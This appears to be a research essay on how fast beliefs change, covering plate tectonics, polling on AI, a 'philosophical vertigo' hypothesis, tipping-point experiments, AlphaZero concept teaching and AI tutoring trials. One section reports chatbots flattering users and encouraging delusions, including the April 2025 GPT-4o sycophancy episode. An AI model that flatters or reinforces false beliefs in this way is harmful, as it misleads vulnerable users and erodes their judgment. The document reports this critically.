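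American public opinion on evolution has changed even more slowly. Around 1980, legislators in 14 states introduced bills to require creationist views in science classes, though none had passed when Time published *"Scientific" creationists challenge the theory of evolution*. *Is America Evolving on Evolution?*, an essay in Scientific American, compares the polls to the film *Groundhog Day* because the same questions kept getting the same discouraging answers, though it also reports some more recent change. The share of Americans who told Gallup that God created humans in their present form within roughly the last 10,000 years fell from 44% in 1982 to 37% in 2024, or about one point every six years.

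Evolution is an extreme case because many people have religious reasons to reject it. They might have similar reasons to reject the idea that a machine has a mind.

### The year geology changed

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single mass and then drifted apart. He pointed to matching coastlines, rocks and fossils on both sides of the Atlantic. But he could not name a force strong enough to push continents through the ocean floor, and most geologists rejected the idea for half a century.

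*Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* reviews how geologists came to accept that continents move. In 1960 Harry Hess suggested that new sea floor forms at ridges in the middle of the oceans and spreads outwards, carrying the continents with it. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, and cooling lava records the field's direction. If Hess was right, the sea floor should have matching magnetic stripes on either side of a ridge. In April 1966, the audience at a meeting of the American Geophysical Union saw magnetic measurements from the Pacific with a remarkably symmetrical pattern. The geologist Ursula Marvin dates the change among American scientists to the following winter, and says it was well under way by the spring of 1967.

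Other writers give quite different speeds. The philosopher Michael Ruse writes in *What Kind of Revolution Occurred in Geology* that geologists changed their minds almost literally overnight. The physicist James Trefil says it took them less than five years. The historian Naomi Oreskes sees a "slow convergence of ideas and evidence", according to Physics Today's *Plate tectonics "holds lessons for today's debates about human-induced climate change"* (2013).

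Science News' *50 years ago, continental drift began to gain acceptance* reprints a report from 29 April 1967, which is a useful check because its writer did not know whether the theory would be accepted. The report describes geologists as split between those who found the evidence for continental drift "formidable" and those who thought it fell short of proof. Even then, some sceptics changed their minds in stages, first conceding that plates had moved during the last 200 million years and later accepting that they had also moved before that (NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2*).

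Most of these accounts are compatible because they cover different periods of the same history. About 55 years passed between Wegener's proposal and its general acceptance, and the last stage took perhaps one to five years. An AI model could plausibly set off a similar last stage in a field where evidence has been accumulating for decades, but would be much less likely to do so in a field with little evidence so far.

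The evidence also has to be easy to follow. In the 1950s, physicists found from the magnetism of old rocks that Europe and North America had probably once been joined. This persuaded Keith Runcorn, who led one of the research groups, but few geologists. Dan McKenzie, who helped to create the theory of plate tectonics, thinks geologists were right to hold back. The conclusion depended on a long chain of assumptions, and he says such chains are rarely correct in the earth sciences. The symmetrical magnetic stripes on the seafloor needed much less explaining. A correct discovery by AI that only a few specialists can follow might also persuade few other people.

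The geologist Tanya Atwater came to understand plate tectonics in a single night, when McKenzie and a colleague explained the geometry of plates to her. She wrote that the random facts in her head suddenly fell into place, "like an explosion inside". She then used the theory to work out the geology of the western United States, which is a good sign that she had understood it and not just been excited by it. But she already knew the facts that the theory organized, and someone who didn't could have heard the same explanation without having that experience.

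Some evidence from geology also goes against Planck's principle. Hektoen International mentions a study in which older geologists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones. *How does a new theory come to be accepted?* (Wray, 2011) reviews evidence that Kuhn was mistaken about the roles of younger and older scientists in such changes. However, the sociologist John Stewart found that before the 1960s, geologists who had published more were more hostile to continental drift. These findings could both be true, because established geologists had the most to lose from a doubtful theory but could change their minds with little risk to their careers once the evidence was strong.

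### When a leading scientist dies

Azoulay and colleagues tested Planck's remark in what Kuhn called normal science. They identified 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They used a program that compares the content of papers to find 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked, and matched these with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

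After a scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison group, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators usually write about 11% of the subfield's papers. If 100 papers would otherwise have appeared, there would instead be about 9 from collaborators and 97 from other people, so the subfield would grow slightly.

The number of outsiders' papers that ranked among the most-cited 1% of all papers from their year rose by about 38%. The growth came entirely from papers that cited no earlier work in the subfield, which suggests that outsiders brought ideas from elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. They found little sign that the leading scientists had used their influence over grants or journals to keep others out.

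Planck was therefore partly right about everyday biology, though the 8.6% rise is modest. The study counted papers, and the extra papers came from newcomers, so perhaps nobody already in the subfield changed their mind.

### New ideas in old speeches

Historians can also look for changes in the words people used. In *Individuals, Institutions, and Innovation in the Debates of the French Revolution* (2018), Alexander Barron, Jenny Huang, Rebecca Spang and Simon DeDeo looked for such changes in more than 40,000 speeches by about a thousand speakers in the Revolution's first parliament. A program grouped words that tend to occur together into topics, so the researchers could describe each speech as a mixture of topics, such as half taxation and half the Church.

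They then calculated how surprising one speech would be to someone who expected the mixture in another. If p is a topic's share of the speech and q is the share the listener expects, the surprise is the sum of p × log₂(p/q) over all topics. They used it to define three quantities:

- Novelty is a speech's average surprise compared with the speeches just before it.
- Transience is its average surprise compared with the speeches just after it.
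- Resonance is novelty minus transience.

Suppose recent speeches have been 90% about taxation and 10% about the Church, and a deputy gives one split evenly between the two. Its novelty is 0.74. If later speakers return to the old mixture, its transience is also 0.74 and its resonance is zero, because the new emphasis did not last. If later speeches are 60% about taxation and 40% about the Church, its transience is only 0.03 and its resonance is 0.71.

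Most of the novel speeches had little lasting effect, but the parliament leaned towards new ideas, since more novel speeches tended to have higher resonance. Speakers on the left, such as Robespierre, introduced more new patterns of words, while those on the right, such as the Abbé Maury, tended to preserve old ones. About halfway through the parliament's existence, committees that worked outside the main debates gained much more control over what it discussed and decided. So the change in ideas depended on new procedures as well as on great speeches.

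A speech can have high resonance without influencing the speeches after it. When King Louis XVI tried to flee the country in June 1791, the first speaker to mention it would have scored highly, because others were going to discuss it anyway.

Written records also leave out what everyone takes for granted. Skeptical Science's *Is the climate consensus 97%, 99.9%, or is plate tectonics a hoax?* reports that only 29% of the abstracts of 331 geology papers endorsed plate tectonics, all of them implicitly. The rest took no position, though hardly any geologist still doubted the theory. Researchers could measure resonance in scientific papers or newspapers around the release of an AI model, but many people now write with language models, which could change their wording without changing their ideas.

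### Telling a jump from a change of slope

If a belief changes abruptly, repeated measurements of it should show a break. An interrupted time series, like the one for Go, tests for one by fitting a line on each side of the event:

y = a + bt + cD + d(t − T)D

Here y is the measurement at time t, and T is the time of the event. D is 0 before the event and 1 after it, so the last two terms apply only afterwards. The starting level is a, and the original slope is b. The jump c is the event's immediate effect, and d is the change in slope.

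Suppose 20% of people held a belief at the start of 2024, and the share was growing by 2 percentage points a year. An event at the start of 2026 adds 5 points at once and raises the growth to 3 points a year. At the start of 2028 the share would be 20 + 8 + 5 + 2 = 35%, compared with 28% without the event.

A forecast that a new model will suddenly change people's beliefs implies a large immediate jump (c). The deaths that Azoulay and colleagues studied mainly changed the trend (d), since the outsiders' extra output kept growing for years. The study's comparison group also helps rule out other causes.

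The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally.

| Survey | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% |
| December 2022 | 38% |
| August 2023 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. If T is that date, the equation gives a slope of about 1 point a year before the release, a jump of about 14 points, and a slope of about −1 point a year afterwards, so d is about −2.

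The jump is far too large to be sampling error, but GPT-4 may not have caused it. ChatGPT had come out only two weeks before the December 2022 survey, so most of its effect on opinion was still to come. In the spring of 2023, well-known researchers also warned publicly that AI might cause human extinction. A jump on any date between the second and third surveys would fit the data equally well. The slope before the jump is very uncertain because it depends on a one-point difference between two polls.

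Concern has barely changed since then. It was 51% in August 2024, the month before the first reasoning models appeared, and 50% in June 2025. Those models brought the clearest break in Epoch AI's index. People seem to have reacted strongly when they first noticed chatbots, but hardly at all to this later jump in what the models could do.

Surveys of AI researchers show a similar step. Between 2016 and 2022, their median forecast for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people moved only from 2061 to 2060. By late 2023 it was 2047, as Katja Grace and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. But the 2023 survey drew on a wider group of researchers, and the wording of the question affected the answer even more than the year of the survey did. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the median answer was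 2116.

### No good series on AI minds

People's concern about AI and their timelines for it differ from their beliefs about what AI is. No adequate series of surveys exists to test for ontological shock. Researchers would need to ask comparable people the same question about AI minds in many surveys, both before and after the releases of 2026.

The AIMS survey, which the Sentience Institute runs in the United States, comes closest to measuring such a change. Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues found that people attributed more of a mind to AI in 2023 than in 2021, and that by 2023 one in five adults thought some AI systems were already sentient. But two surveys are not enough to distinguish a sudden jump from a steady rise. If 10% of people held a belief in the first survey and 16% held it in the second, two years later, the share could have grown by 3 points a year or by 6 points in a day.

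Combining results from different surveys is even less reliable. Pollak and colleagues cite 2025 YouGov polling in which about 10% of adults believed AI was already conscious. Placed after the 20% from AIMS, this figure would suggest that belief in AI minds had halved while chatbots became much more capable. More likely, the results differ because the surveys used different wording and offered different answers.

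The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the same people twice, but it asked how important AI would be, not what they thought AI was. The second survey also ended before the autumn model releases.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem five days later. If belief in AI minds had risen between August and October, even a monthly poll could not have shown which event caused the change. Pollsters could help separate such effects by questioning the same panel every week and asking what its members had used or read about since the last survey.

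### Philosophical vertigo

There is no good data series on beliefs about AI, so the fullest account of a sudden change in them is by Pollak and colleagues, published in August 2026. Philosophical vertigo combines ontological shock, a loss of agreement about whom to believe, and a sense of urgency. Pollak and colleagues accept that each has occurred before, but think it is new for all three to occur together and reinforce one another.

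They propose two pathways to the condition, one of which is public. News, advertising, warnings about deepfakes and arguments between experts put pressure on the meanings of words such as "person", "evidence", "memory" and "ownership". People can usually adjust one such idea while the others stay the same. If many shift at once, it becomes hard to tell whether the world has changed or only the way people use words. When the biologist Richard Dawkins declared in 2026 that he believed his AI was conscious, some people might have seen a symptom of illness, others bad philosophy, and others a sign that mainstream opinion was catching up.

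The private pathway is conversation with a chatbot. Pollak and colleagues treat what a chatbot tells its user as testimony, and they worry more about how the user comes to weigh testimony in general than about any one false belief. A chatbot's warm manner, consistent personality and memory of earlier conversations may all lead people to trust what it says more than they should.

If a chatbot praises good and bad ideas equally, its praise is not evidence that an idea is right. But a user who assumes that right ideas are six times as likely to be praised as wrong ones will raise their estimate that an idea is right from 10% to 40%, and then to 80% if they ask again the next day and count the same praise as new evidence.

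Pollak and colleagues expect the two pathways to strengthen each other. Someone who has heard serious people discuss whether AI is conscious may more readily believe a chatbot that seems conscious. They also doubt that explaining the technology would help much, because people respond socially to computers even when they know they are dealing with a computer. Shanahan has proposed the "Garland test", named after the writer of the film *Ex Machina*. A machine passes if people think it is conscious while knowing that it is artificial. Pollak and colleagues think current systems already pass with many users.

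Younger people more often say that AI is sentient, but one hypothesis is that they grew up with talking software and may have had fewer beliefs to revise. Older people may be less likely to change their view, but more shaken if they do. To detect this difference, a survey would need to ask people what they believe, whether they used to think otherwise, and how the change felt.

### Clinical cases and the GPT-4o episode

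Pollak and colleagues support their account partly with clinical reports of people who developed grandiose or paranoid delusions after chatbots encouraged false beliefs. A few of these people had no recorded history of severe mental illness. The outcomes have included hospital treatment, suicide and homicide. Pollak and colleagues call these cases sentinel events, meaning warnings of a wider problem.

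Such reports can show that something happens, but not how often. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot, and 25 in every 100,000 of them would develop psychosis for the first time in a given year even if they had never used one. That is 25,000 people, and many of them would probably talk about AI, because people's delusions have always drawn on the culture around them. In many of the reported cases the person was older than is usual for a first psychosis, which is some reason to suspect a different cause, but older patients' cases might also attract more attention.

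The closest thing to an experiment came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Pollak and colleagues call this period an unintentional natural experiment. Members of online communities that believe in an AI awakening often say their outlook changed then. Nobody has yet measured how many people were affected, or whether such changes spiked at all.

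The members' memories are weak evidence of a spike. They come only from people whose outlook did change, and someone who has often heard that April 2025 was the turning point may remember their own change as happening then. That month OpenAI also gave ChatGPT a memory of earlier conversations, so the flattery may not have been the main cause. The company did not at first offer this feature in Britain and much of Europe, so researchers could compare users there, who had only the flattering model, with Americans, who had both.

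An ordinary poll would probably have missed the episode, so the lack of a spike in the polls does not prove that the episode was harmless. If 10% of people believe AI is conscious and a pollster questions 1,000 people before an event and another 1,000 after it, the share has to rise by about 2.6 points to be distinguishable from chance. A rise of half a point would represent more than a million American adults, but detecting it would take about 28,000 people in each poll.

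For now, philosophical vertigo is a hypothesis based on theory, clinical reports and a few polls. Some people have plausibly experienced it, but there is much less reason to think that whole societies have. Pollak and colleagues offer no measurements showing when it began or linking it to successive generations of models. They also make the hypothesis hard to refute, because both doubt and loud certainty can count as symptoms. Shanahan works for Google's parent company and owns shares in it, and Pollak and Morrin have had a grant from OpenAI to study psychological harm associated with AI.

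### Slow destabilisation

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by superintelligent AI, with an accumulative one that has no single moment of shock. In the accumulative case, manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and loss of trust each do limited damage, but together they gradually wear down a society's ability to recover. She compares this to a frog in slowly heating water.

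Kasirzadeh writes about the collapse of societies, a much larger change than a shift in what people think minds are. Pollak and colleagues borrow her idea for the gradual part of their account, in which chatbots slowly alter people's habits of attention and disagreement. The disruption they call "acute" is sudden only on the timescale of a civilisation, and they allow that it may be less abrupt for individuals, so their account does not predict that people will change their minds in the month a new model appears.

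In an interrupted time series model, gradual damage appears in the slope. If trust in shared sources of information falls by 2 points a year, no survey will show a discontinuity, but trust will be 30 points lower after 15 years. An average can also stay level while people's views diverge. One future that Pollak and colleagues fear is "atomisation", in which each person and their chatbot settle on their own standards of truth. If half the public became surer that AI is conscious and the other half surer that it is not, the average answer might not change, so researchers would have to measure the spread of answers.

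In Kasirzadeh's account, a society that has been losing resilience for years may suddenly collapse after a shock it could once have survived. If that shock were the release of a new model, surveys would show a large jump at that date, and people might blame the model for damage that had been building up for a decade. Surveys could correct this mistake only if they had begun before the damage was obvious.

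## Experiments on tipping points and learning from AI

Surveys rarely show what caused a change in belief. Experiments make causes much easier to identify because researchers decide at random who gets the treatment. Researchers can't give a new generation of AI to a random half of the world, but they have tested some smaller claims on which the forecasts depend, such as that a determined minority can convert a majority and that people can learn a concept from a machine.

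### A quarter of the group

In Granovetter's model, one person's threshold can decide whether a whole crowd joins in, but nobody can observe the thresholds of a real crowd. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* by creating small communities and varying the size of the minority.

The researchers recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs looked at a picture of a face, and each player typed a name for it. Players earned money if the two names matched and lost money if they didn't. They saw only their partner's choice and didn't know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then introduced confederates, who kept using a different name.

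Earlier estimates of the minority needed to overturn a convention ranged from 10% to 40%. In five groups, confederates made up at most 21% of the members and failed every time. On average, only 6% of the other players in these groups were using the new name by the last round. Confederates succeeded in the other five groups, where they made up at least 25% of the members. Minorities of 25–27% converted between 72% and 100% of the other players, and a minority of 31% converted everyone. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success. If the minority's size had no effect, there would be a 1 in 252 chance of the five successes falling in the groups with the five largest minorities.

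A simple rule can explain such an abrupt change. Suppose players remember their last 12 partners and use whichever name most of them used. If 20% of the group are confederates and everyone else keeps to the old name, the chance that at least seven of a player's last 12 partners used the new one is about 0.4%. With 25% confederates it is 1.4%, and with 30% it is 3.9%. Each player who switches makes others slightly more likely to switch. Below the tipping point, though, players who switch usually meet enough people using the old name to switch back, as they did in all the failed groups. A rule of this kind predicted 80% of players' choices, although Centola and colleagues had estimated the memory length from the same players.

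"Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention" stresses that the 25% threshold is not universal. In its simulations, a smaller minority could convert people with short memories, while converting people biased towards the old convention took a slightly larger one. The experiment was also short, so a minority of 21% might have won if the game had gone on longer.

Beliefs about reality differ from names for a face in more important ways. A face has no correct name, and the players earned money by agreeing with whomever they met next. Someone deciding whether a chatbot has a mind may have arguments, religious convictions and friends to consider, and gains little by agreeing with strangers. Players who adopted the new name also hadn't come to believe anything new about the face. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can suddenly change what they say, but weak evidence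 that they can suddenly change what they think.

This result does not show that the United States is five points short of a tipping point on AI sentience, even though one in five American adults in the AIMS survey thought some AI systems were already sentient. Unlike the experiment's confederates, most of those adults do not keep pressing their view on random strangers whatever the reply. A popular chatbot is closer to a confederate in one respect, because it can give millions of people much the same answer. Centola and colleagues raise a similar concern about governments and organisations that place undercover posters in online communities to change what people there treat as normal.

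### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

A group can adopt a new name in a few minutes because there is nothing to understand, but a new concept is harder to pass on, especially if no person has put it into words. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to extract such concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and it plays better than any person.

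AlphaZero represents a position as thousands of numbers. Before moving, it explores possible continuations and chooses one. The researchers compared the numbers along the chosen line (z⁺) with those along a line that the program had rejected (z⁻). They then looked for a set of weights, v, that scored the chosen line at least as high at every step:

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Many sets of weights can satisfy this condition, so the researchers favoured those in which most weights were zero. Each result was a candidate concept, a small group of features that increase together when AlphaZero follows a certain kind of plan. They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something. They took positions from games in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger, disagreed about the best move. This steered the search towards ideas that the program had learned late in training.

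The researchers tested whether each candidate concept was useful for teaching. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on examples and tested it on new positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then discarded 27.1% of the remainder because they could not describe them consistently better with AlphaZero's own games than with human games. At these rates, 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both stages.

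Each grandmaster first tried puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
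| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, where a pawn could attack it, and then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This drew the pawn forward and weakened the black king's defences, so White could later give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and still have the better position. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two out of four after it.

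The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. If improvement and decline were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be improvements about 5% of the time. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

A larger problem is that the grandmasters had no comparison group. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a grandmaster might look harder for surprising moves without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they point out that players at this level already look for such moves. Their test on the earlier version of AlphaZero was better designed, because they also trained a copy on ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games, and that copy improved much less. The same comparison with human players would show whether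 the grandmasters had also learned something specific.

The lessons suggest that people can learn from a machine's internal knowledge even if nobody can explain it to them, since the researchers found it hard to say exactly what the puzzles for one concept had in common. But the grandmasters' new ideas mostly combined familiar ones, such as sacrifices and weakened kings, in unfamiliar ways, much like the changes in Go.

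This study appeared more than six years after the main paper on AlphaZero's chess, which was published in 2018. Players learned from the program's published games in the meantime, but they could not learn some of its concepts until researchers developed a way to find and teach them. A new model could likewise contain valuable concepts for years before anyone learned them, so its effect on human understanding might be delayed.

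### What AI tutors add

World champions studying hand-picked puzzles are unusually good students. Most people will use a new model as an ordinary chatbot, and several recent trials have tested what people learn from chatbots.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tutors with human ones. The 2,383 participants took part of a practice GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. They then spent an hour with an AI tutor, an expert human tutor or unrelated videos, and took a second test without help. AI tutoring raised scores by about six percentage points more than the videos did, which is up to two extra correct answers out of 27. The average gain with AI was 0.6 points smaller than with a human tutor. The researchers had decided to count any difference under about four points as equivalent. That margin is generous when the whole benefit is only about six points,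 but the measured difference was much smaller.

More capable models did not clearly teach better. Gemma 4 31B, an open model that cost about seven cents a session, matched the human tutors. Gemini 3.5 Flash produced about the same gain as GPT-5.5 Pro for a twentieth of the price. In mathematics, students sent more messages to tutors that replied quickly, and those who sent more messages solved more practice problems and learned more. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a stronger, slower model could be a worse tutor.

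Northcutt and colleagues tested people immediately, so their study can't show how much anyone remembered a month later. They also had no group that practised GRE problems alone, so some of the benefit may have come from the practice itself.

Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial of a longer course of lessons in Sierra Leone. Researchers randomly chose half of 48 mathematics classes, with 1,763 students in all, to use Google's Gemini in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned these lessons, had students work in pairs and led a discussion afterwards. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the other classes, enough to move an average student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% range of 0.03 to 0.49. Google ran the trial of its own product, but an outside organisation wrote and administered the tests.

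Students who were already good at mathematics gained the most. The trial's estimates imply that a student one standard deviation above the average would gain about 0.45, while a student one standard deviation below it would gain only about 0.06. If AI tutors work this way elsewhere, a better model could widen the gap between those who understand a subject and those who don't.

Partway through the trial, Google replaced the model the students were using, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Gemini 3.0 Pro. The students took tests only at the beginning and end of the course, so the results cannot show whether they learned faster with the newer model.

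*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied low-performing students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. During daily remedial mathematics sessions, randomly chosen students used Khan Academy, an online practice program, with an AI tutor designed to coach them without giving answers. They gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, similar to the usual gains from Khan Academy without AI. Students seldom used the tutor. Oreopoulos said a keen student could learn well from it, but "most students don't use it that way" (quoted by Chalkbeat).

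University trials have been more positive. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (2025) reports that access to an AI tutor raised the exam scores of 334 students by 0.23 standard deviations. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), which covers 7,200 students over three semesters, reports that students learned more because of AI tools their instructors designed for their own courses.

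The differences between these trials depend less on the model than on how people used it. In Sierra Leone a teacher made the conversation with Gemini part of the lesson, while in Tennessee students could ignore the tutor. In another experiment, *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found the most promising results on a delayed test when AI help was part of a system that required students to master each exercise. Those gains were only marginally significant and mostly on material the students had practised. A much more capable model would not by itself change any of these arrangements.

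### Feeling that one understands

In the trial at 19 universities, students learned more but did not rate their courses more highly. The opposite can also happen. Northcutt and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Hamsa Bastani and others in high-school mathematics, in which unrestricted AI help raised students' scores during practice but lowered them afterwards, when students worked alone. Students who saw their practice scores rise would have had good reason to feel that the lessons were working.

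Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, call this gap "Epistemia". They define it as plausible language taking the place of evaluating a claim, so that people feel they know something without having judged it. A search engine gives users documents to compare, while a chatbot gives them one fluent answer, which may well be correct. Someone who learns from a reliable source that Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem knows that the theorem is true, but a smooth summary of the proof could make them wrongly think they know why.

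Psychologists have a simple way to measure such mistakes. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, then to write out step by step how they worked. Most people rated their understanding lower afterwards. Rozenblit and Keil called this initial overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth.

A similar method would suit AI explanations. Suppose one group learns about a topic from a chatbot and rates its understanding at 6 out of 7, while another group works through a textbook and rates its understanding at 5. Both groups then explain the topic and solve new problems without help. If the chatbot group solves 40% of the problems and the textbook group 60%, the more confident group understood less. A poll would have recorded only confidence, so after the release of a new model, more people could say that AI has helped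 them understand the world even if they can explain less of it.

### News of life on Mars

People who forecast ontological shock expect an emotional reaction as well as a change of belief, but people may be poor at predicting how they would react to news they have never received. *How Will We React to the Discovery of Extraterrestrial Life?* (Kwon, Bercovici and colleagues, 2018) investigated this using the discovery of extraterrestrial life, which many people expect to be momentous.

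In the first study, 501 Americans imagined that scientists had found microbes beyond Earth, and described how they would react and how humanity would. In the second, the researchers randomly gave 505 other people one of two real *New York Times* articles with the dates removed. The articles were a 1996 report of possible fossil microbes in a meteorite from Mars and a 2010 report that scientists had created a synthetic cell. A program counted the positive and negative words in what people wrote.

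| Reaction | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Own, to an imagined discovery | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| Humanity's, to an imagined discovery | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| To the article about Mars | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| To the article about the synthetic cell | 5.1% | 2.0% |

People expected humanity to take the news considerably worse than they would themselves. Those who read the article about Mars reacted even less negatively than the first group had expected to react themselves. The two groups did different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people overestimate how badly others will react to strange news. Forecasters who expect AI to shock the public could be making the same mistake.

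Kwon and colleagues concluded that people saw more risk than reward in the imagined discovery, which seemed to contradict the other results. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.0 for concern about risks and 2.5 for excitement about rewards. But their paper describes 1 as strong agreement and 7 as strong disagreement. If the scale ran that way, people were more excited than concerned, and this result doesn't contradict the others.

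The second study's design would work well for AI. Researchers could randomly assign people to read a real report of a theorem proved by an AI system or one of an equally famous theorem proved by a mathematician. If the articles were otherwise similar, a difference in reactions would be due to the machine's role rather than the excitement of a discovery. Kwon and colleagues' articles differed in length by about 500 words. The Mars article produced slightly more positive feeling than the other, but the difference was only marginally significant.

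Counting emotional words can't detect ontological shock, though, because people's emotions about a piece of news don't show whether it changed their idea of what exists. The Mars article may not have changed readers' beliefs much anyway, because polls that Kwon and colleagues cite found that most Americans, Britons and Germans already believed in some form of extraterrestrial life. Researchers running an AI version of the study would need to ask people before and after reading what kinds of things can have a mind.

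Unlike AI models, fossil microbes also can't hold a conversation, do anyone's job or claim to be conscious. Kwon and colleagues caution that people might react quite differently to intelligent aliens than to microbes. Their participants responded within minutes to a single article, whereas philosophical vertigo is supposed to develop through months of headlines and private conversations. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use a chatbot or do without one for several months, but those without one would still see the headlines.
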